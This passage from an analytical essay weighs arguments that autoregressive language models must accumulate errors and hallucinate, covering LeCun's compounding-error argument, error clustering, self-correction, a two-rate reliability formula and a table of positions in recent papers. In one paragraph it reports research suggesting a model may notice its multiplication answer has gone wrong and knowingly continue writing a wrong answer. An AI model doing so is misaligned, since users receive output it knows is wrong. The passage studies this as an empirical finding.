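If the error rate is 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another are doomed. Unlike the diagonal argument, his argument is about error rates on ordinary tasks.

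The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never undo them.

Errors are not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that after a mistake at an important point, the model continues consistently with it, so errors cluster. Chakrabarti's measurements of consecutive claims are consistent with this. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer answers. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average, but if the answers with errors have ten each, 90% of answers have none.

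A model can also correct its errors by writing that the last step was wrong and redoing it, even though it cannot delete tokens it has written. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per token, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers end up correct.

Some recent papers still assume that mistakes are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot itself undo an early local error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption by scoring text on its distance from the correct text, using a measure that later tokens can never reduce. This suits tasks in which every token matters, but not reasoning models, whose users need only the final answer to be right.

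Models do not always correct themselves. Zhao and colleagues found gpt-oss-20b reasoning its way into a guess. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes a different failure in multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so mistakes earlier in the answer should not affect it. Yet models predicted that digit more accurately when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model may detect that its answer has gone wrong and continue as if its task were to write a wrong answer.

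Arbuzov and colleagues offer a replacement for LeCun's formula:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as facts and logical steps, and the other tokens have a much lower error rate. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. But splitting the tokens into two groups does not by itself help. If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key tokens, and the error rate is 1% for those and 0.01% for the rest, the answer is free of errors only 37% of the time.

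The improvement depends on also assuming that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If k stays at 90 and the other tokens stop producing errors, a 10,000-token answer has a 40% chance of being correct. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance is about 1 in 21,000, hardly better than LeCun's figure. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slow growth of k as a hypothesis, and say that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one test. Clustering and self-correction are therefore better objections to LeCun's argument than the new formula is.

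LeCun's argument also has little bearing on missing facts. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a mathematics test from taking a majority vote over several attempts, which works because reasoning errors differ between attempts. Voting cannot supply a fact the model lacks. But an answer of "I don't know" takes only a few tokens, however long a response the model could have generated.

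### Who holds which position now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 conflict less than their titles suggest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that every model hallucinates on some queries, however large or well trained. Suzuki and colleagues accept this result and dispute only its practical importance.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that developers can reduce hallucination when users' questions resemble the training data, but argues that it is inevitable in an open world, where questions may differ from that data. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to how developers train and test models rather than to an inherent defect. They still do not predict perfect accuracy, because they expect some questions to remain unanswerable.

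| Position | Held by | Claim that the position depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No amount of scale removes every error | *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* | Every model gets some input wrong |
| Hallucination is unavoidable in an open world | *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* | Models keep getting a noticeable share of unfamiliar questions wrong |
| Errors build up as answers get longer | *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* | Models get a noticeable share of long tasks wrong |
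| Errors need not build up exponentially | Arbuzov and colleagues | Denies that long answers must fail |
| Errors can become as rare as anyone likes | Suzuki and colleagues | Denies that the diagonal argument implies a noticeable rate |
| Models can avoid falsehoods by abstaining | Kalai and colleagues, Imamura | Denies that models must state falsehoods |

The claim that models must state falsehoods even when they could decline to answer has the weakest support. Banerjee and colleagues rely on it when they say that no fact-checking mechanism can eliminate hallucination, but a checker that blocks every statement it cannot confirm is a counterexample.

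The remaining disagreement is about hallucination rates. Suzuki and colleagues assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the training data, while the open-world argument is that they don't. That argument is clearly right for questions about events after training, which no amount of older text can answer. But a model gets such a question wrong only if it tries to answer without looking anything up. How often it does that depends on what post-training has taught it to do, and none of these proofs sets a minimum.
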